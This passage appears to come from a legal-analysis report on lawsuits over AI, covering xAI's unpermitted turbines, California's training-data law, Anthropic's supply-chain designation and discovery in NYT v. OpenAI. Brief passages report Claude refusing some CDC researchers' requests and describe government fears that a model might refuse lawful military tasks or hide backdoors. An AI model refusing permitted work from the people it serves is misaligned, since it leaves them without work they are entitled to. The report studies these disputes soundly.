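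For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. On July 25, 2025, it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it would use portable turbines until it had a permit for a permanent plant. Four days later, in a two-paragraph letter, the department agreed that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months.

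| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2025 | First turbines arrive in Southaven |
| February 13, 2026 | NAACP gives notice that it will sue |
| March 11 | Mississippi issues a permit for a different, permanent plant |
| April 14 | NAACP sues in federal court |
| May 6 | NAACP asks for a preliminary injunction |
| June 15 | Federal government asks the court to dismiss the case |
| October 19 | Judge Debra Brown refuses the government's request |
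| October 30 | Brown refuses xAI's own motion to dismiss |

In its complaint, the NAACP asked the court to bar xAI from running the turbines unless it complied with the Clean Air Act, to make it install the best available pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

### Citizen suits and the 60-day notice

The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source of air pollution. In an area like Southaven, a major source is a plant that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog.

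The act's citizen-suit provision lets private people and organisations sue a polluter in federal court. For most claims, they must first give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The polluter can use that time to comply, and the government can use it to bring its own case, which blocks the private suit if officials pursue it diligently.

The NAACP sued 60 days after its notice. The notice did not slow xAI down, and according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), satellite photographs showed that six more turbines appeared between March 3 and April 14. A 60-day wait would take up two-thirds of a 90-day training run. A plaintiff can skip the wait for one kind of claim, that a company is building a major source of air pollution without the required permit.

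### Why breathing the exhaust is enough

An organisation can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone. One NAACP member, a nurse, rents a home less than a mile from the turbines. She says she breathes their exhaust every day, worries about asthma and lung disease, and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple who live five and a half miles away use their garden gazebo less than they would like and invite relatives less often.

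These members do not claim that the turbines have already made them ill, and under *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) they do not have to. Laidlaw ran an incinerator in South Carolina and repeatedly released more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. The trial judge found no proven harm to the river, but people who lived nearby swore that they had stopped fishing, swimming or picnicking there because they feared the pollution. The Supreme Court held that this was an injury, because standing depends on harm to the plaintiff rather than to the environment, and the neighbours' reaction was reasonable.

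The plaintiffs in *Clapper* took precautions out of fear of surveillance, but this did not give them standing because they could not show that anyone was listening to them. The Supreme Court contrasted their case with *Laidlaw*, where nobody disputed the company's discharges and the only question was whether the neighbours' fear was reasonable.

The size of the risk therefore matters less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the exhaust raises the nurse's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and that a new AI model raises it by the same amount. The two risks would count equally in a calculation of expected deaths. She can sue over the exhaust because it is reaching her lungs now and affects her more than someone in Ohio. Congress has also prohibited running such a plant without a permit. The risk from the model, like the harms Hunt feared, is speculative and falls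 on everybody.

xAI argued that the NAACP lacked standing, as Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports. Brown held that the plaintiffs had "statutory standing", meaning that the act authorises them to sue. They will need sworn evidence of their injuries later in the case, and the NAACP has already filed declarations from six members.

### Evidence from outside the fence

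The NAACP assembled its case without access to the site. According to its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), public records requests produced emails in which xAI's consultant told the state how many turbines had arrived and which models they were. On October 31, 2025, a photographer flew over the plant and photographed 18 turbines. Ordinary photographs cannot show which turbines are running, so he also used a thermal camera, which showed that at least nine were. The news outlet Floodlight later filmed running turbines with a thermal drone. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's law firms, dates that footage to nearly two weeks after the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits.

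| Site and date | Number from xAI or its consultant | Number from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, June 2025 | 15, in the permit application | As many as 35 |
| Southaven, autumn 2025 | 18 | 18 in an aerial photograph |
| Southaven, winter 2025–26 | 27 | At least 27 in satellite photographs |
| Southaven, April 2026 | | 33 in a satellite photograph |
| Southaven, June 2026 | | 57, according to Route Fifty |
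| Southaven, October 2026 | 69 | 69 |

The last row combines the count in Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) with the company's plan for removing the turbines. The two sides' counts for Southaven largely agree, and their dispute is about the law. The Memphis figures do not necessarily conflict either, because xAI may have applied only for the turbines it meant to keep.

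The NAACP estimated the pollution from the turbine models named in the emails and the manufacturers' specifications. It did not need to measure the exhaust, because the legal threshold depends on what a plant could emit. Actual emissions may be much lower, since only half of the turbines in the thermal image were clearly running.

The NAACP also used modelling by xAI's own subsidiary, which had found that pollution from the permanent plant would reach levels regulators treat as significant up to 20 kilometres away. The unpermitted turbines, at the same address, could emit about four times as much nitrogen oxide as the permanent plant.

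An opponent of a training run has no comparable evidence. Outsiders cannot tell from heat what the chips are computing, and no manufacturer publishes a specification that would let them calculate how dangerous a model will be.

### Power first, permit later

The Clean Air Act is supposed to let neighbours comment before construction starts. Mississippi followed that process for the permanent plant, publishing a draft permit in January 2026 and inviting comments. But it exempted the temporary turbines, so neighbours could object only once the turbines were there. The NAACP therefore had no difficulty with ripeness, since its members were already breathing the exhaust, but xAI has had the electricity throughout the case.

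Musk announced on January 17, 2026, that Colossus 2 was operational. About 9.4 months (286 days) later, Brown refused to dismiss the suit. Emberson and Edelman estimate that the longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months. xAI could therefore have completed a training run that long at Colossus 2 before the court decided the case could go ahead.

The state's 12-month limit has not constrained the company much. It applies to each turbine separately, so one that arrived in July 2026 could stay until July 2027. According to Mississippi Today, the state also let some turbines run five extra months because the permanent ones were late. The NAACP called this kind of arrangement "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan".

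### The October rulings

The federal government joined the case to seek its dismissal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that the Constitution gives the power to enforce federal law to the executive branch, so private plaintiffs cannot continue a suit when the executive objects. It also argues that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* describes this as the first time the United States had joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to demand its dismissal.

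Brown let the government join but found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the act that would let it dismiss the suit on its own. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that she did not consider the national security concerns relevant. If the government could end neighbours' suits at will, those suits would fail whenever officials favoured the polluter.

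xAI's main defence was that the turbines were mobile. EPA rules treat a gas turbine as stationary if it does not move while working, even if someone has mounted it on a vehicle. The smaller turbines at Southaven are almost 100 feet long, weigh over 200,000 pounds and stand on concrete pads. In the ruling of October 30, which The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) describes, Brown held that they are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She has not yet found xAI liable. But the parties largely agree about which turbines are there, so xAI has lost much of its defence.

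The ruling did not shut down any turbines. Mississippi's regulator said it was not a party to the case and the order did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. Brown had not decided the request for a preliminary injunction by October 30, 177 days after the NAACP made it, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December. Setty (2026) reports in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that the government has asked for permission to appeal.

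The NAACP can meet the *Winter* test more easily than most opponents of AI, because the pollution is happening now and money cannot restore someone's health. Its case is weakest on the public interest. Brown thought national security was irrelevant to whether the government could dismiss the case, but a judge deciding on an injunction may have to consider it, as the Supreme Court did in *Winter*, which concerned the Navy's use of sonar.

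She could reduce the conflict by stopping only the turbines that lack equipment to remove nitrogen oxides. The 14 smallest of the original 27 turbines had this equipment and supplied 182 of the 495 megawatts. The Memphis permit limits 15 turbines of the same model to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the 14 in Southaven performed as well, stopping the other 13 would remove about 95 per cent of the potential nitrogen oxide emissions and leave xAI with over a third of the electricity.

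### Challenging the approval instead

When a government has approved a project, opponents can ask a court to review the approval. In July 2025 the British government granted planning permission for a large data centre on a former landfill site at Iver, Buckinghamshire, overruling the local council. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, and Global Action Plan, an environmental charity, challenged the decision in the High Court. In January 2026 the government conceded that the permission should not stand. It had decided that the project needed no environmental impact assessment because certain measures would limit the damage, but it had not made sure that the developer would be legally bound to carry them out.

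The challengers at Iver obtained this concession before the data centre was running, which the NAACP could not do in Southaven. But when a court cancels a planning permission for this kind of error, the government can correct the error and approve the project again.

American courts have become less willing to intervene over environmental studies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, but an appeals court overturned the approval because the board had not sufficiently studied the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). It told judges to defer to agencies about what such a study should cover, and held that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects and that a flawed study does not automatically invalidate an approval.

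*Seven County* concerned NEPA, the statute that the collider's opponents used. The decision makes it very hard to argue that an agency approving a power line for a data centre must study the dangers of the models that a company will train there. It does not weaken the NAACP's suit, because the Clean Air Act requires a permit and pollution controls, not just a study.

English law is broader but would probably not cover AI risk either. In *Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court required a council to consider the emissions from burning the oil that a proposed site would produce, because the burning was practically inevitable. The judges did not extend this reasoning to products whose eventual use is too uncertain to assess, and the harm a future model might do is uncertain in the same way.

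Other legal challenges target state approvals of data centres' power supplies. WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026) reports that three groups asked a Louisiana judge on December 2 to stop the state's utility regulator from using a fast-track procedure. The regulator was expected to vote two weeks later on seven gas plants for Meta's Hyperion data centre. The groups say the regulator adopted the procedure without telling the public what would change. Even if they win, the regulator could still consider the plants under its ordinary rules.

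### What an order about electricity can achieve

An order against the turbines could slow training considerably. Suppose a run needs 100 days at 1,000 megawatts, and on day 40 a judge orders 495 of those megawatts shut off. If computing speed falls in proportion to power, the remaining 60 days of work take 60 × 1,000 / 505, or about 119 days, and the run ends on day 159 instead of day 100. The company could shorten the delay by using spare capacity elsewhere, if it had any, or by taking electricity from other work, such as answering users' questions, and the judge would have no reason to prevent either.

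Penalties alone would have little effect. One violation a day at the maximum rate would cost xAI about $45 million a year, while IBTimes UK puts the company's announced investment in Southaven at $20 billion. Even three violations a day would cost less than 1 per cent of that sum each year.

xAI can also end the dispute by changing its equipment. In August it said it would replace the temporary turbines with a permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) gives July 2027 as the company's date for removing all 69. The permit of March 2026 allows 41 turbines with 1,200 megawatts, more than twice the capacity of the original 27, and limits nitrogen oxides to about 423 tons a year, a quarter of the NAACP's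 estimate for those 27. If xAI complies, the neighbours will have cleaner air and the company will have more electricity for training.

The NAACP would have got what it asked for, but someone hoping to prevent a dangerous model would have gained a delay at most, since xAI could train the same model on the new plant's power. A delay might still help a plaintiff in a separate suit about the model itself, because the judge would have longer to rule before the weights exist.

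## xAI v. Bonta and Anthropic v. Department of War: developers challenge the government

AI developers also sue governments that regulate or punish them, and these suits are judicial review in the strict sense. xAI has challenged a California law on training data, and Anthropic has sued the US Department of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself) for designating the company a security risk. xAI has lost so far, while Anthropic has won in one court and lost in another. Hunt's complaint failed for lack of standing, but standing has not stopped either developer.

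### A disclosure law that nobody had enforced

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to develop any generative AI system that Californians can use. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since 2022. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

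Nobody had enforced the law at that point, so California argued that xAI had no standing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that the attorney general had issued no guidance and that the statute has no enforcement clause of its own. He expected the state to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which the four nonprofits later used in their suit.

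Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court for the Central District of California disagreed. He found a credible risk of enforcement because xAI had complied only in part, plainly wanted to disclose no more, and had no assurance from the state that it would not enforce the law (PPC Land, 2026). The Supreme Court had allowed this kind of pre-enforcement suit in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), where an anti-abortion group wanted to repeat accusations against politicians that an Ohio law on false campaign statements arguably prohibited. The Court let the group sue without first breaking the law and waiting to be prosecuted.

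xAI's injury depended on uncertain steps too, much like the one in *Clapper*. The attorney general had to judge the summary inadequate, decide to sue and persuade a court. But California's law told xAI what to do, so the company had to choose at once between publishing information it considered valuable and risking a penalty. The surveillance statute in *Clapper* required nothing of the plaintiffs, who feared what the government might do to their contacts.

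### Why xAI's evidence fell short

Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, 47 days after the company filed it. xAI mainly argued that the law takes its property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. Trade secrets can be property, but xAI had to show that the summary would reveal some. It described how AI companies in general compete over their choice of data, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal criticised its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

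Unlike Hunt, who had no access to what happened inside OpenAI, xAI had all the relevant evidence about its own training data but left most of it out. Describing a secret in a public filing would destroy it, but courts accept such evidence under seal, so xAI could have shown the judge one distinctive dataset without revealing it to competitors. Sokhansanj also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their own summaries. If California accepts those as sufficient, xAI will have to explain why it alone would lose secrets by doing the same.

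xAI also argued that the law compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment. It wanted the judge to apply strict scrutiny, the test that laws seldom survive. Bernal thought the law probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives customers facts with which to compare products. Under the intermediate test for such speech, California has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The record was too thin to settle the second part. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", words that MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reproduces, but the *Winter* test requires likely success. He was less impressed by the claim that "dataset" is too vague a word, given how easily xAI used it in its own complaint.

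xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit on March 17. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a policy organisation that supports the law, xAI filed its opening brief on May 15, and California's response was due on July 15. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has urged the judges to apply a more relaxed test than Bernal did. So has a coalition led by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which argues that xAI has already complied without apparent harm, as Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its brief. The Ninth Circuit does not seem to have ruled by early December, and the law remains in force.

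The appeal matters to outsiders because disclosure laws are one of the few ways they can learn about training without suing. CAIDP argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it unless the developer discloses its data. A high-level summary might not be detailed enough to show this. But Sokhansanj warns that if xAI's speech argument succeeded, it could also undermine California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act, which both require developers to disclose more about safety.

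### The designation of Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. A contract dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security and compelled Anthropic to supply it. The account of these events in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is largely undisputed.

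On February 27, after Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On March 4, Anthropic received Hegseth's formal designation, dated March 3, which excluded it from supplying national security systems.

Hegseth had invoked two statutes that companies must challenge in different courts. A company challenges the use of 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from 2010, in a federal district court. A company excluded under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, must file directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

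| Date in 2026 | California (§ 3252) | D.C. Circuit (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| March 26 | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic | |
| April 8 | | Judges refuse to suspend the exclusion |
| August 27 | Final ruling, mostly for Anthropic | |
| September 25 | | Judges uphold the exclusion, 2–1 |
| October 13 | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

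Anthropic's injury was easy to identify. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also claimed that the government was punishing it for its views. Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after suing. By the end of October, the NAACP had been waiting ten times as long for a decision on its own request.

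### Two courts and the same facts

In August Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down the designation under § 3252 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would. The department's only justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, written after the two announcements of February 27. In it Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and said Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are a "black box".

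That left the department's distrust of Anthropic, which came largely from what the company had said in the press. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for those statements violated the First Amendment. She also found that the government had violated the company's right to a hearing and had skipped steps the statute requires.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under § 4713. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling and accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the 2018 act covers interference by "any person", not only by an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse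 a military task.

| | Lin, on § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Can Anthropic interfere with a deployed model? | No | It does not need to, because training can build in the restriction |
| Steps the department skipped | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless, since they would not have changed the decision |
| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |

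Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 act also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition for rehearing argues that the majority's reading turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. This is a serious objection, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority could answer that the Secretary must still show that the refusals threaten national security, but it did not demand much evidence of that.

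The two rulings can stand together. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the § 3252 designation and the related actions of other agencies, while the department may use the 2018 act to keep Claude out of its own contracts. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. On November 18, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The full D.C. Circuit had not decided that request two days later, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

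Neither court considered whether Anthropic could train or sell its models. In its reasoning, however, the D.C. Circuit let the government treat the dispositions a developer trains into a model as a security risk. A future agency could make the opposite complaint, that a model refuses too little.

### How national security affects the evidence

Judges reviewing a government decision normally look at the administrative record, which the agency compiles from the documents it relied on. Anthropic did not see the documents behind its designation until after it had sued. The 2018 act also lets the government show classified material to the judges without showing it to the company.

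Judges then defer to much of what they read. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour, as Steptoe explains. The court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of AI during a military conflict.

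Deference affected how the two courts treated two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin observed that the record did not explain what worried the executive, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then told the department he had no objection. Steptoe's account of the D.C. Circuit ruling describes what seem to be the same two incidents as reasonable grounds for fearing that Claude might refuse to cooperate when lives were at stake.

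Both readings are defensible. An incident that caused little harm can still be evidence of a future danger, and judges are bad at predicting military danger. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. His objection is strongest on predictions of military danger. But Anthropic knew more than the government about how the technology works and could prove it, and the claim about backdoors failed.

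Lin also relied on the government's own behaviour, which no secrecy rule could keep from her. On March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records further evidence from the litigation itself, in which government lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. That position was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement.

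An outsider who sued over a military model would have none of these advantages. The outsider could not contradict the government's description of how the model works and would have no emails with the department. If the government also said that stopping a training run would endanger national security, judges would be deferring to a prediction that favored the developer.

### An order that ended before a court could rule

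The designation restricted who could buy Claude for defence work. The Commerce Department's export-control directive of June 2026 affected deployment more, because it took Claude Fable 5 off general release for 19 days. By comparison, the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition, even on an expedited schedule.

A lawsuit against the directive would also have faced a legal obstacle because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional claims, such as due process, but it could not simply have argued that the department had acted unreasonably. Even a regulated company may therefore have no effective way to get a court to review a short emergency order.

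### When the government does nothing

If an agency learns of a dangerous model and decides not to act, the developer has no reason to sue, and anyone else who sues in federal court faces two obstacles. The first is standing, which is hard to show under *Lujan* when the plaintiff wants the government to regulate someone else. The Supreme Court took the same approach to states in *United States v. Texas* (2023), when it held that Texas and Louisiana had no standing to make the federal government carry out more immigration arrests.

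The second obstacle is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the states' use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because an agency has to choose how to use limited resources and does not coerce anyone by refusing to act.

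The presumption has limits:

- Congress can tell an agency when it must enforce a statute, which gives a judge a standard to apply.
- The justices left open whether a court could intervene if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties.
- A refusal to make a rule is different from a refusal to enforce one. *Massachusetts v. EPA* concerned the first kind, and the Supreme Court reviewed it.
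- A court can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, such as publishing a report by a deadline. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to extend this to a general duty to protect wilderness land from off-road vehicles.

None of these exceptions helps much with AI at present. Congress has not told any agency when it must stop a training run, so there is no federal duty that a plaintiff could ask a court to enforce.

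### Who enforces the state laws

California and New York have imposed duties on frontier developers but leave enforcement to public officials. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, which gives private parties no right to sue.

SB 53 makes an exception for certain employees who report catastrophic risks. If they suffer retaliation, they can sue and ask for an interim order. Such a suit protects the employee's job, but it might also reveal internal evidence. The four nonprofits are trying to bypass the attorney general by using the Unfair Competition Law, but a judge may think the legislature deliberately made the attorney general the only other enforcer.

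An outsider could ask a court to order an official to act. California courts, unlike federal ones, allow citizens without a personal injury to seek an order enforcing a clear public duty. SB 53 contains some such duties, such as the requirement that the state's Office of Emergency Services publish an anonymised annual report on serious AI safety incidents, starting in 2027. If the office published nothing, a resident could probably get a court to order the report. But the resident could not get an order requiring the attorney general to sue a developer, because that decision involves judgement about evidence and priorities.

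The resident may also lack the facts to press for enforcement. The incident reports that developers send to the state under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so an outsider may never learn of a violation the attorney general could have pursued. State officials can still choose to use broader powers, as Florida and eight other states did in their consumer-law suits.

### The EU AI Act

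The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more power over AI developers than any American agency has. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models, which include large language models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, fine providers, and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out who can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, and normally gives them two months to do so. A member state can sue without showing any interest of its own, and a developer can sue over a decision addressed to it. Anyone else usually has to show that the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Direct concern, the easier of the two to show, means the decision itself changes their legal position.

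The leading case on individual concern is *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963). The Commission refused to let Germany lower the duty on imported clementines, and a German importer sued. The Court of Justice rejected the suit because anyone could become an importer of clementines. To be individually concerned, a person must have attributes or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, much as if the decision had named them.

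The test is awkward for widespread dangers because the more people a decision endangers, the less any of them stands out. In *Greenpeace v. Commission* (1998), the Court of Justice refused to hear residents of the Canary Islands and environmental groups who objected to EU funding for two power stations there. In *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* (2021), families whose livelihoods suffered from climate change argued that EU emission targets were too weak. They said that each of them suffered differently, but the court held that this was not enough to meet the test.

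For a frontier model, the rules would work roughly as follows:

| Who wants to sue | Commission restricts the model | Commission decides not to act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Has no reason to |
| Member state | Yes | Possibly, if the Commission had a duty to act |
| Company whose product uses the model | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Safety organisation or resident | Probably not | Almost certainly not |

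Article 265 of the treaty provides a separate action for failure to act, but a private person can use it only to obtain a decision that the Commission should have addressed to them. The AI Act gives companies that build on a model an express right to complain about its provider, but it does not guarantee that the Commission will open a case.

EU lawmakers have made an exception for the environment. Under the Aarhus Regulation, qualifying organisations can ask an EU institution to reconsider a decision that may breach environmental law and challenge its answer in court. An organisation worried about a model's misuse cannot use that procedure, but lawmakers could create a similar one for AI.

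### Is the asymmetry justified?

There are good reasons to give developers easier access to the courts than outsiders. A government order can take away a company's income or, as Lin found, punish it for speaking, and often only a court can stop this. People who want more regulation can still lobby, publish evidence and vote.

Enforcement also requires choices that judges are badly placed to make. Suppose an attorney general has enough staff to investigate five developers and receives complaints about thirty. If each complainant could get a court order compelling an investigation, judges would set priorities one case at a time, without seeing the other complaints. Voters can at least hold the attorney general responsible for how he or she chooses among all thirty.

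Developers also reasonably fear endless suits, because defeating one objector does not normally prevent another from suing. Suppose 20 organisations each have a 10 per cent chance of persuading a judge to halt the same project. If their chances are independent, there is about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one succeeds, even though every judge probably thinks the case is weak. That figure is too high in practice, because later judges read earlier rulings and can combine similar cases, so the chances are not independent.

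The arguments about accountability are weaker when voters don't know what the government has declined to do. If incident reports are confidential and the training run is secret, nobody can punish an official for ignoring them. Elections also come too late if the harm can't be reversed. And an agency that expects lawsuits only when it acts has a reason to do too little, because a cautious official who is unsure about a model can avoid litigation by leaving it on the market.

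*Heckler*'s point about coercion is also less convincing for AI than it may have been for the drugs. An agency that does nothing does not coerce the public, but it may leave people exposed to a danger that only the agency knows about and can stop.

Legislatures could narrow the gap without letting everyone demand a prosecution. US campaign finance law lets a person who has filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission challenge its dismissal in court. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters did this when the commission declined to make a lobbying group disclose its donors and spending. The Supreme Court held that the voters were injured because they lacked information a statute entitled them to, even though millions of other voters lacked it too. A federal AI disclosure law could create a similar right. If the agency rejected a complaint for a bad reason, the judge would send the decision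 back, and the agency would still choose whether to act.

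## The New York Times v. OpenAI: finding out what happened in training

An outsider, unlike xAI, normally gets evidence about a developer's training data only through discovery. The copyright suits against OpenAI are the fullest example so far of what discovery into a large model can produce. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan on December 27, 2023, alleging that the companies had copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other publishers also sued, and the court now handles the cases together. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides most disputes about evidence. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting in November 2026 for a ruling on whether the copying was fair use.

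The publishers wanted to establish how much of their work OpenAI had used in training and how often ChatGPT repeats it to users. OpenAI had the records on both.

### Inspecting the training data

On February 23, 2024, the Times asked for documents about the training data. OpenAI agreed to let the publishers inspect the data under supervision, and they spent five months negotiating the terms. At a hearing on September 12, 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told Wang that the company had no tools for searching the data efficiently. They proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI supplied. Wang ordered the parties to set it up.

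Most public information about the inspection comes from one side, in a motion for sanctions that the publishers filed in July 2026 (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They describe nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches in progress. They also say that OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine in November 2024. OpenAI disputes this in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, saying that the Times had requested a change to the machine's setup, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. On either account, the experts had to repeat work.

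The publishers then negotiated for another three months over searches that OpenAI would run itself. They say the company delivered the results nine months after telling Wang that it could not do such searches efficiently, which would put the delivery in about June 2025. Searching for a known article is one of the easiest ways to examine a training set, because a matching passage shows that the article is in it, but getting the results still took about 17 months from the complaint.

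### Preserving the conversations

The evidence on the second fact was in ChatGPT's logs of its conversations with users, and OpenAI was deleting some of them in the ordinary course of business. A party must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The Times reminded OpenAI of this duty in January 2024, and a year later the publishers asked the court to enforce it. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, Wang declined on January 22, 2025 to order OpenAI to keep all the logs, but asked whether it could anonymise the conversations or set some of them aside.

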